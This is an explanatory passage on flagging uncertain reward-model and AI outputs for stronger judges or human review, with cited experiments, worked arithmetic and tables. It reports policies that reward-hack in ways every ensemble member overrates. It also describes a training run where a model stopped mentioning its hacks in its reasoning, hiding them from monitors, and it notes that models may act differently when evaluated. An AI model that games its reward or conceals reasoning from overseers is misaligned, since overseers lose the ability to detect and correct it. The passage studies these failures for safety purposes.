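A risk–coverage curve leaves out what happens to the cases a system hands over. If a stronger judge decides them, the gain depends on how much more accurate the judge is than the reward model on those cases, as in the triage rule of Okati and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues tested such a system with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, as the judge. When their reward model's uncertainty about a pair of responses exceeded a cut-off, DeepSeek-R1 compared the two on six criteria, including correctness and safety, and picked one or declared a tie. As a baseline, the researchers sent the judge the same number of pairs chosen at random.

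The table shows accuracy in per cent. The possible gain is the difference between using the reward model alone and having the judge decide every pair.

| Test | Pairs judged | Reward model alone | Random pairs judged | Uncertain pairs judged | All pairs judged | Possible gain captured: random | Possible gain captured: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 | 4% | 38% |
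| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 | 36% | 86% |
| RM-Bench, all | 10.7% | 68.0 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 88.1 | 10% | 18% |
| RM-Bench, all | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 45% | 69% |
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 10.7% | 44.9 | 48.0 | 49.2 | 78.9 | 9% | 13% |
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 44.1% | 44.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 78.9 | 42% | 60% |

For the hard subset, the share of pairs judged refers to RM-Bench as a whole.

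On RewardBench, sending fewer than a tenth of the pairs to the stronger judge captured 38% of the possible gain, about four times what the same number of randomly chosen pairs should capture on average. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, sending about a tenth of the pairs captured 13% of the gain, barely more than random selection should. In the hard pairs, the worse answer has the more attractive style, and the reward model can be confidently wrong about them. For errors like these, the number of pairs judged matters much more than which pairs the flag selects.

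Even a perfect flag would have left most of that gap. Assuming the hard subset received its proportional share of the calls, correcting an error with every call would have added 10.7 points, or 31% of the possible gain. The reward model was wrong on more than half of the hard pairs, so there were far more errors than calls. A reward model that is wrong more than half the time needs retraining or replacing, since selective judging suits one that is usually right.

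Sending only the uncertain pairs to the judge can also be more accurate than sending every pair, because the judge makes its own mistakes. On the chat questions in RewardBench, the reward model alone was right on 95.8% of pairs, and the judge alone (DeepSeek-R1) was right on 95.5%. Accuracy on chat rose to 98.3% when the judge handled the most uncertain 42.5% of all pairs.

The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, judging the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, compared with 361 seconds for a random 24.1%. Counting only the number of judge calls therefore slightly overstates the benefit of choosing pairs by uncertainty, but this method still gave higher accuracy in less time. Judging the most uncertain 9.2% took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, while judging a random 24.1% took 361 seconds and gave 88.2%. Judging every pair took 1,113 seconds.

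### Small gains after training

Better benchmark scores are useful only if they lead to a better policy. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts, with four responses, and so six pairs, per prompt. They compared the trained policies on three tests of open-ended questions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give the percentage of answers that a judge prefers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and AlpacaEval adjusts this percentage for length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

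| Training | Pairs judged | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5 | 22.3 | 7.47 |
| Reward model alone | 0 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs judged | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.3 | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs judged | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.5 | 7.71 |
| Random pairs judged | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.7 | 7.71 |
| Random pairs judged | 17.5% | 28.5 | 26.0 | 7.45 |

More than 21,000 calls to the judge added 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 0.06 on MT-Bench. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way, so that gain could be due to chance. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge gave a lower Arena-Hard score than sending none, even though the judge's verdicts replaced weaker ones. This suggests that differences of a point or two between runs don't mean much. Still, sending uncertain pairs gave higher scores than sending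 random ones at every budget on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which is weak evidence that the flag helps.

The way the researchers used the judge's verdicts in training may have limited the gain. Every win counted as a reward difference of 2, equivalent to an 88% chance of being preferred, however clear the win was. A familiar pair that the reward model scored 4 points apart therefore counted twice as much as the judge's most confident verdict. The researchers did not train a policy with the judge deciding every pair, so their results don't show how much of the possible gain selective judging captured in training.

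### Judges that ask for guidance

Xu and colleagues suggest extending their system to estimate the judge's uncertainty and pass its hardest cases to an even stronger judge or to people. Google DeepMind had proposed such oversight in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. People cannot check every action of a capable system, so a cheaper AI judge would check most of them and request guidance when uncertain. Verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should match those of the best available oversight 90% of the time.

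Under the proposal, how much review an action gets depends on its consequences as well as on uncertainty. Low-stakes actions pass with little review, obviously harmless or harmful ones get a quick verdict, and actions that are both consequential and hard to understand get the most review. Early checks should have high recall even if most of what they flag is harmless, because an action that passes them gets no later check.

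Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are harmful. A filter that uses little compute might pass 1,000 actions to a stronger model, including 19 of the harmful ones. If the stronger model passes 50 of those to a person, including 18 harmful ones, and the person recognises 15, the process catches 75% of the harmful actions with 50 human reviews. If the person recognised all 18, the process would still catch only 90%.

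The agenda names several obstacles. Language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty, and judges need to be most reliable in unfamiliar situations, where their uncertainty estimates are hardest to trust. A misaligned system might also recognise that a judge is evaluating it and change its behaviour. The agenda describes promising components but does not test a complete system.

### Choosing comparisons for human feedback

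Feedback on flagged cases can also improve the reward model, so that it makes fewer such errors later. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, do this with a method called SHF-CAS. The flag is conflict between the proxy reward and the policy as it stood before training. They reason that a capable policy's own probabilities carry knowledge, so a reward model that strongly contradicts them is either teaching the policy something useful or making a mistake. The method works as follows:

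1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, eight in the main tests.
2. The system ranks the responses by reward and by the policy's probability, and keeps prompts on which the two rankings agree poorly.
3. For each response, it expresses the reward and the log-probability as standard deviations above or below the average for that prompt. The conflict score is the absolute difference between the two.
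4. It keeps prompts whose average conflict exceeds a threshold, up to a fixed budget of responses, and asks for feedback on them.
5. The feedback retrains the reward model, which then trains the policy.

A response with a reward 1.5 standard deviations above average and a log-probability 1 standard deviation below average has a conflict score of 2.5. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, average conflict is about 1.1 when the two are unrelated and 1.6 when one is the exact reverse of the other. The highest threshold in the tests was 1.6, so the prompts that exceeded it were ones on which the reward model nearly reversed the policy's ranking.

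The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so it tends to be lower for longer responses. A reward model that favours length will therefore often conflict with the policy. This could help the flag catch a common bias, but it could also send human reviewers many prompts where the longer answer is better.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on avoiding harmful answers and on giving helpful ones. The policy had 6.9 billion parameters and the reward model 1 billion. For the harm task, the two had trained on different categories of harm with only one in common. No people took part, since GPT-4o or a separate reward model supplied the "human" feedback, and the budget was unlimited. The table shows average scores from a gold reward model after feedback from GPT-4o:

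| Task | Conflict threshold | Random selection | Selection by conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (lower is better) | 1.4 | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| Harm | 1.5 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
| Harm | 1.6 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

Without extra feedback, the scores were 3.92 for harm and −2.32 for helpfulness. Selecting cases by conflict beat selecting the same number at random in every row, which is good evidence that the flag picks informative cases.

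Liu and colleagues also got better results at higher thresholds, which select fewer cases, and they take this as a sign that extreme conflicts are the most valuable. But random selection also improved with fewer cases, by 3.5 points on harm between thresholds of 1.4 and 1.6. Fewer random labels should not make a reward model better, so something else, perhaps the amount of retraining, must explain part of the trend.

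### A budget for interrupting people

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses when a robot learning a task by imitation should hand control to a person. Two flags trigger a request for help. The first is novelty, measured as the disagreement within an ensemble of policies about what to do next. The second is risk, which is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task, where that chance is discounted for delay. The person sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot may request help, and the threshold for each flag is the value that a share α of past states exceeded.

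Hoque and colleagues included risk because familiar situations can also be difficult. A robot threading a ring over a peg may have seen the final approach many times and still fail there. In a simulation of this task, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided attempts after training with both flags, compared with 49 after training with either flag alone. It succeeded in 57 after training in which a person watched and decided when to step in.

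The budget allowed the robot to request help in 1% of time steps. Novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. Together, the two flags used nearly twice the budget because each threshold was set to use all of it. The budget limits how often the robot interrupts the person, but not how long the help lasts. In successful training episodes, the person performed about 44 actions per episode, compared with 20 when the person decided when to step in. Some of the higher success rate may come from this extra instruction.

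Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots. They played a card-matching game between requests for help when using the automatic methods, but watched the robots throughout when using the method that leaves the decision to the person.

| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides when to step in | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger (expected difference from the person's action) | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
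| LazyDAgger (same flag, longer interventions) | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Constant watching gave worse results than responding to well-chosen requests, even though participants had no game to distract them while watching. They also found constant watching more demanding and frustrating than using ThriftyDAgger. They reported similar strain with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them almost three times as often as ThriftyDAgger. Poorly chosen flags therefore use up a reviewer's attention as well as time.

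### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers miss errors, and they also change answers that were right. Lonkar recommends recording both, along with the errors that reviewers correct and the cases they pass on as unresolved. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer corrects an error, and f the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct output. Review reduces the number of errors only if p · d exceeds (1 − p) · f, which means

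p > f / (d + f)

With d = 75% and f = 5%, review does more harm than good when fewer than 6.25% of the reviewed outputs are wrong, so a flag that concentrates errors can make review useful where it would otherwise do harm. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers can check 1,000. If the flagged queue contains 120 errors, review reduces them to 74, because reviewers miss 30 and spoil 44 good outputs. If the queue is chosen at random and contains 20 errors, review raises the number to 54.

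People are also not always better than the model they check. Okati and colleagues trained a system to divide cases between a model and people, and let it give people every case if that worked best. It gave people almost all of the social media posts that might contain hate speech. It kept some images of galaxies for the model, which suggests that people were less accurate on those images.

Reviewers with an AI assistant do not always do better than the AI alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the evidence as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. Having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge has helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not.

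Rare errors are easier to miss than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who seldom finds anything becomes quicker to decide that nothing is there. A flag with high lift helps with this too, because it raises the share of errors in the queue. But a flag for very rare failures may still send reviewers mostly sound cases, and they will then miss a larger share of the failures than they would in a test with many errors.

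Attention also fades with time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. An extra hour of review from the same person may therefore catch fewer errors than the hour before, so protection may not increase in proportion to the reviewer-hours budgeted.

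### Refusing to answer

Chow's rule also covers refusal, with c as the loss from giving no answer. A developer pays for reviews, but most of the harm from refusals falls on users, who must look elsewhere or go without. Suppose a wrong answer does a user 10 units of harm and a refusal does 2. The system should then refuse when the chance of error exceeds 20%. A developer who loses 10 units of reputation from a wrong answer and only 0.2 from a refusal would set the threshold at 2% and refuse many questions that users would want answered.

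Developers can also have a reason to refuse too little. Most tests of factual knowledge count only right answers, so a model that guesses never scores worse than one that admits not knowing. OpenAI (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
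| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered correctly two percentage points less often than o4-mini and incorrectly 49 points less often. It would rank below o4-mini on a test that counts only right answers. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was still high at 54%, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

OpenAI's researchers propose that tests state a confidence threshold t, give one point for a right answer and none for declining, and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong one. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right, which is the condition Chow's rule sets for answering.

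According to *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, training methods that encourage models to refuse or express uncertainty often make them less helpful. The paper finds that truthfulness and helpfulness call for the same behaviour on most training samples and conflict on only a small subset. It therefore proposes adjusting the trade-off on that subset, which applies the idea of a conservatism budget to refusal training.

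A system can also fall back on a weaker model instead of refusing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The user then gets a worse answer rather than none, and for an ordinary question the difference in quality may be small. Because a mistaken flag does less damage than it would with a refusal, the developer can tolerate a less precise flag. But this fallback protects only against harms that require a strong model. If the concern is that an answer may be wrong, switching to a weaker model is likely to increase the risk.

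For systems that act in the world, doing nothing is not always safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall. Blocking the system's next action is not enough, because the car still needs steering. The paper suggests substituting an action from a more trusted AI system, or generating several alternatives from the same system and taking the least suspicious one. If all of them look suspicious, that is a reason for a closer audit.

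## Errors that no flag marks

Outputs that the flag does not mark get no extra caution, whether the flag triggers a penalty, a review or a refusal. If the flag marks 10% of outputs, the other 90% are left out. Targeting flagged outputs therefore works only if the errors that matter are more common among them than among outputs overall, and if training does not move errors to outputs that the flag misses.

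### Shared and individual error

Many flags rely on disagreement between judges, meaning reward models or language models that score the same response. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into two parts. The shared part, c, is the same for every judge, as when all of them overrate long answers. The individual part, u, differs from judge to judge. If the two parts are independent and all J judges are equally accurate, then

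error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. A shared error moves all the scores by the same amount. It leaves the distances between them unchanged, so disagreement does not register it, and it moves the mean by its full size, so averaging does not reduce it. Disagreement measures only individual error, which is also the only part that averaging removes.

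Suppose five judges score essays and jokes. On essays, they all respond to the same misleading features, while on jokes each judge makes its own mistakes:

| | Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.2 |
| Jokes | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A gate based on disagreement flags the jokes, although the average score for an essay has more than five times the error variance of the average score for a joke. The budget therefore goes to the jokes, which are the safer case because averaging has already removed four-fifths of the variance.

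Disagreement is a better guide when shared error is about the same everywhere. If the shared variance were 0.2 for both kinds of text, the error variances would be 0.25 for essays and 0.4 for jokes, and the gate would flag jokes, the riskier kind. Disagreement fails as a guide when shared error is concentrated on outputs the judges agree on.

Selecting by score then favors responses whose average score is still too high. For normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the highest average score among K responses exceeds that response's true quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the average score. With 32 responses, the limit is 2.70 points for essays and 1.18 for jokes. Removing all the individual error from the essay scores would lower the essay limit only to 2.63.

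### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

More elaborate statistics on the same scores would not solve the problem. Suppose a policy gives two responses to a prompt equally often, and every judge scores A at 6 and B at 4. Two different situations fit these scores:

| | True quality of A | True quality of B | Every judge's error on A | Every judge's error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges are right | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
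| Judges share an error | 4 | 6 | +2 | −2 |

The scores are identical in both rows, so any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result for both. That includes disagreement, correlations between judges and any scheme for weighting the judges. Yet in the second row the judges rank the two responses in the wrong order.

To prove the general case, Afrin and Shihab also take any amount h that varies between responses to a prompt and averages zero, add it to the true quality of each response, and subtract it from every judge's error. Each score is quality plus error, so no score changes, but the shared error does.

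The proof by Moya and colleagues about training records works the same way. Getting around the limit requires either evidence from outside the panel, such as a verified answer, or an assumption about how judges err, for example that a few hidden factors cause all the mistakes they share. An estimate that relies on such an assumption is only as good as the assumption.

### Tests on real judges

Afrin and Shihab measured how independent real reward models are. If errors have an average correlation of ρ, then averaging J judges reduces error as much as averaging

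J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

fully independent ones. For the essays in the example, ρ is 0.8 and five judges are worth 1.2. Four real reward models from three model families were worth about 1.5.

These four judges did better than one, but mainly at avoiding inflated scores. When picking the best of 32 responses from one small generator, a single judge overstated the quality of its pick by 1.19, while the four together overstated it by 0.80. The amount by which the pick fell short of the best available response dropped only from 1.80 to 1.62. Results were similar with a second generator.

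The figure of 1.5 may be too low because the test measured every judge's error against a separate reward model. That model makes mistakes too, and each one looks like an error that all the judges share.

A second test avoided this by using arithmetic word problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and for about 37% of the problems at least one answer was right. Five reward models then chose among the answers under six different rules:

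| Rule | Problems with a right answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| CARE, which models hidden shared factors | 9.2% |
| Plain average | 10.0% |
| Weights based on the judges' error correlations | 10.8% |
| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

Penalising disagreement solved one more problem out of 120 than the plain average did, and none of the five alternatives differed from the average by more than chance could explain. The formulas predict this result when most of the remaining error is shared. But the test was small and covered only one task, with a weak generator that got just 3% of its answers right, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

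### Hacks that every reward model scored highly

Three years earlier, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google had found the same limit in policy training (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task as a reward model. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the kind they had trained on. The researchers then trained policies against single reward models and against ensembles of five, and looked for habits that this training had created.

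| Task | Change in outputs after training against an ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | About 50% of answers took the form of a list, compared with 8% in the preference data |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length doubled, as did the longest sequence of characters shared with the post |
| News summaries rewarded for factual accuracy | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

The ensemble prevented none of these habits, because all its members scored them highly. In the dialogue task, three of the five members each produced the same surge in lists when used as the only reward. The increase in copied text is weaker evidence than the others, since a summary twice as long will usually share more characters with its source anyway.

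The news task shows how judges can share an error even when the data has no odd features. A summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so every accurate judge of factual consistency will reward brevity. The error comes from a gap in the goal that all the judges were trained on, so no amount of extra training data for that goal would make their scores disagree.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the other cases to how ensembles extrapolate. Members tend to disagree about examples near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data they can all be wrong in the same way. One example is the length bias that Gao and colleagues described, which appeared in the Reddit summaries. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but every member gave high scores to much longer summaries.

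As the policy trained, the reward models increasingly disagreed on how to rank outputs, particularly when the models came from different pretraining runs. A disagreement flag would therefore have marked more outputs as training went on, some of them correctly, but it would still have missed the lists and the long summaries.

The evaluator can also make the same error as the reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data detected less reward hacking than a general-purpose language model not trained on that data. A developer who tests a flag against a gold model trained on the same preference data will therefore tend to overestimate how well the flag works.

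### Confident wrong answers in finance

A flag can also rely on a single model's confidence in its own output. Such a flag misses answers that are wrong but confident, which are often the most harmful because a reader has no reason to doubt them. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how many of these errors different flags catch.

Three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each answered about 6,100 numerical questions on company filings. Wang counted an answer as confident if the model repeated it in all eight further attempts. Between 5% and 19% of all answers were confident and wrong. The flags then selected 20% of answers for review, without access to the eight attempts.

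Two of the flags used the model's output. One asked the model whether its own answer was true, and the other combined this with the probabilities that the model had assigned to its words. Two more used probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. One probe read them just before the model started to answer, and the other read them over the course of the answer. The table gives the range for each pair of flags:

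| Model | Confident wrong answers, as a share of all answers | All errors caught: output flags | All errors caught: probes | Confident errors caught: output flags | Confident errors caught: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 37–38% | 38–45% | 23–25% | 38–40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 36–38% | 33–38% | 7–11% | 26–30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 32–38% | 39–44% | 22% | 33–34% |

Reviewing a random 20% of answers would catch 20% of the confident errors on average. The output flags caught barely more than that for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama they caught far fewer, with a lift of 0.35 to 0.55, even though their lift over all errors was almost 2. A developer who measured only the lift over all errors would have missed this.

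This is probably because a queue ordered by lack of confidence takes unsure answers first. About 65% of Llama's answers were unsure, so they could use up the entire 20% budget. Only 17% of Qwen's answers were unsure, which left some of the budget for confident ones.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a confident error does. Llama had over six times as many unsure errors as confident ones. The flag based on asking the model about its own answer caught about twice as many of the unsure errors as random review would. By this measure, random review would prevent more harm only if a confident error did roughly ten times as much harm as an unsure one.

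The comparison is somewhat biased against the output flags. Answers that the model repeats every time also tend to be answers to which it gives a high probability, so those flags were bound to work less well on this group. But these are the answers that remain once a deployed system has dealt with the ones the model is visibly unsure about.

Probes did better than output signals on mistakes that don't show in the wording. When a model had used the right figures but calculated wrongly, the trained combination of output signals ranked a confident wrong answer as more suspect than a confident right one 50% to 56% of the time. The probe that used the whole answer did so 70% to 74% of the time. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from surface features of the text, because a similar probe on an untrained network reached about 63% in a pilot test over all answers.

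Even the best probe left 60% of the confident errors unreviewed. Probes also need labelled answers from the task they are used on. When a probe was trained on one of two financial datasets and tested on the other, it usually did worse than the second dataset's own output flags. The study concerns answers rather than rewards, so it shows how a confidence flag can fail but not how often a reward flag does.

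### How a penalty moves errors

All of these tests measured where errors occurred at one moment. During training, the policy changes in response to the penalty, which can change where they occur.

Suppose a policy can give a good answer or one of two bad ones, both of which the proxy reward overrates. The flag marks only one of the bad ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the gate subtract 2 points from flagged outputs, on top of an ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.2. The formula for the best policy then gives these probabilities:

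| Output | Reference policy | Proxy reward | Best policy without the gate | Best policy with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 98% | 1.0 | 33% | 64% |
| Flagged error | 1% | 2.0 | 49% | under 0.01% |
| Unflagged error | 1% | 1.8 | 18% | 36% |

The gate nearly halves the total share of errors, from 67% to 36%, but the unflagged error becomes twice as common. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability that the flagged error loses goes to the other outputs in proportion to how likely they already were, and the unflagged error still has the highest net reward.

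The share of flagged outputs falls from 49% to almost nothing, but it would fall just as far if the policy had become sound and the unflagged error did not exist. A falling flag rate therefore cannot show whether errors have become rarer or have moved to where the flag does not detect them.

GARDO's controller would treat the two cases alike. He and colleagues designed it to penalise fewer images when average uncertainty reaches a new low. If the generator shifted to errors that the two auxiliary models also overrate, uncertainty would fall, and the controller would penalise fewer images just as the errors became harder to detect. Ten consecutive reductions would take the flagged share from 10% to 3.5%. This is an inference from the intended rule, since He and colleagues report no such episode. The published formula would more likely keep the share near 10% even as uncertainty fell.

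GARDO's GenEval results fit this account but do not establish it. The trained generator improved on the two auxiliary models that the flag uses, but not on the two preference models outside the flag. This could be because errors moved to where the flag could not detect them, or because the flag could not detect them from the start.

### A penalty on written reasoning

The clearest recent case of a penalty changing what a monitor could see comes from Google. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

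Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), compares the beginning and end of this run. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who counted only mentions of hacking would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The rise in hacking may have another cause, because training against a flawed reward tends to increase hacking even without a penalty.

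The analogy with gates is loose. In Google's run, the model kept taking the same kind of shortcut but stopped writing about it, whereas in the three-output example the policy switches to a different error. The run was also small and not part of any production model, and most hacks still appeared in the reasoning at the end.

A flag is hardest to evade when passing it requires some of the quality that the developer wants. To escape GARDO's flag, an image generator has to make pictures that two other models rank higher, and if those models judge well, many of the pictures will be better. A model can drop a few words from its reasoning, however, without losing any reward. Google's run is therefore strong evidence against penalising a signal that the policy can hide this easily, and weaker evidence that errors will get past a gate that uses other scorers.

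### More varied judges

Defenders of ensembles can reply that these failures occur because the judges are too alike. With less similar judges, part of the shared error would become individual error, which averaging reduces and which shows up as disagreement. In the essay example, if each judge's total error variance stayed at 1.25, lowering the correlation between judges from 0.8 to 0.2 would cut the error variance of the average from 1.05 to 0.45 and raise disagreement from 0.2 to 0.8.

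Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models work better when their members are pretrained separately. They used reward models with 3 billion parameters to choose among summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the original policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared one pretrained model and 90% for ensembles with separate pretraining. With separate pretraining, the larger model's score also fell less often during policy training.

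However, getting much variety is hard. The hacks in the earlier table all persisted with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately but still learned from the same human comparisons. Judges from different companies may not be much more independent. Afrin and Shihab cite a panel of nine leading models from seven families that was equivalent to about two independent votes. By their formula, this corresponds to an average correlation of 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent votes.

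### Checks from outside the panel

The proof about shared error does not apply once a developer has information that the judges did not supply. An exact check, such as a known answer or a test that a program must pass, is best where one exists. Wang's probes partly qualify, because they learn from answers that the researcher has marked as right or wrong.

Where no exact check exists, a developer may use another learned judge, but this needs care. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, neither of which was in their panel. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on arithmetic problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that one model rated highly tended to score low with the other. At least one of the models must be a poor guide to quality on those open-ended prompts, and the scores don't show which one.

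Two imperfect outside judges can correct for each other's noise if their errors are unrelated. The method measures the panel's error against each judge and takes the covariance of the two results. The outside judges' own errors cancel on average in this calculation. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, a single noisy outside judge gave an estimate of 1.626 and the pair gave 0.623. The simulated errors were independent by design, but the errors of two language models trained on much the same text may not be.

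Outside checks also need a lot of data to provide a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of checked answers to calculate an upper limit on the panel's error variance. The median estimate was only 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the limit was not useful. They calculate that an informative limit would need about 100,000 pairs. Detecting that a flag misses many errors takes far fewer pairs.

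### A small penalty on every output

A developer can also keep a weak KL penalty on all outputs alongside the gate. The developer doesn't need to know where the unflagged errors are, because the penalty limits how far the odds of any output can rise. In the three-output example, the unflagged error scores 0.8 points more than the good answer. With β = 0.2, the best policy multiplies the error's odds relative to the good answer by 55. Raising β to 0.5 reduces that factor to 5 and the error's share of outputs from 36% to 5%.

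Coste and colleagues' results support this combination, since their cautious ensembles prevented the fall in gold reward only when used with a small KL penalty. Their reward models all learned from one gold model's labels, so the test may not have included many of the shared errors that appear with human data. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies learned their habits even though the objective already included a KL penalty, which shows that a uniform penalty can be too weak to help.

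Penalizing every output has the usual drawback of uniform caution. If errors stayed where they were and returns were linear, the same budget would prevent more harm on flagged outputs. The case for a uniform penalty therefore depends on the chance that the flag misses some errors, and that case grows stronger the longer training continues.

Resetting the reference policy weakens the protection, because each reset lets the odds grow again from their new level. If the developer in the example resets the reference once and trains to the best policy a second time, with β = 0.2 and the gate still in place, the unflagged error rises from 36% of outputs to 97%. Without the gate, the two kinds of error would together make up more than 99% of outputs, so the gate now does little good, though it still does no harm. Each reset has a smaller effect in GARDO, whose rounds are much shorter, but it still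 weakens the protection.

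## Checking the cases that were not flagged

A developer who reviews only flagged outputs learns how often the flag is right but not how many errors it misses. In the running example, a flag marks 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and those 1,000 contain 120 of the 200 errors. If reviewers catch every error in the flagged outputs, they record 120 errors in 1,000 reviews. They would record the same result whether the other 9,000 outputs contained no errors, 80 or 800, so the flag's recall could be 100%, 60% or 13%.

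### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get a second, definitive test for the illness. Calculations that leave out the unverified patients then overstate the first test's sensitivity, which is the medical term for recall.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan therefore finds 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction for verification bias scales each group up to its full size. Fifty in 75 becomes about 67 in 100, and 5 in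 40 becomes 50 in 400, so the corrected sensitivity is about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

This correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to be ill than those who did not. If doctors chose the 40 patients because they had felt a lump, cancer would be rarer among the other 360 than among those 40. User complaints about an AI system are a similarly biased sample, because users report the errors they notice. If a developer instead checks a random sample of unflagged outputs, the assumption holds by design.

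Because the court had already ruled on all 1,000 cases, Saka could count the wrong decisions that were not reviewed. A deployed system rarely has a record like this.

The audit should also check unflagged outputs to the same standard as flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when positive results are checked with a better reference test than negative results. A developer would create this bias by having people review the flagged outputs and a cheaper AI judge check the rest, if the judge misses the same errors as the flag.

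### What a random audit can show

Suppose reviewers check 300 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs, chosen at random, and find no errors. If a share p of the unflagged outputs are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that. More generally, the 95% upper limit after n checks without an error is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

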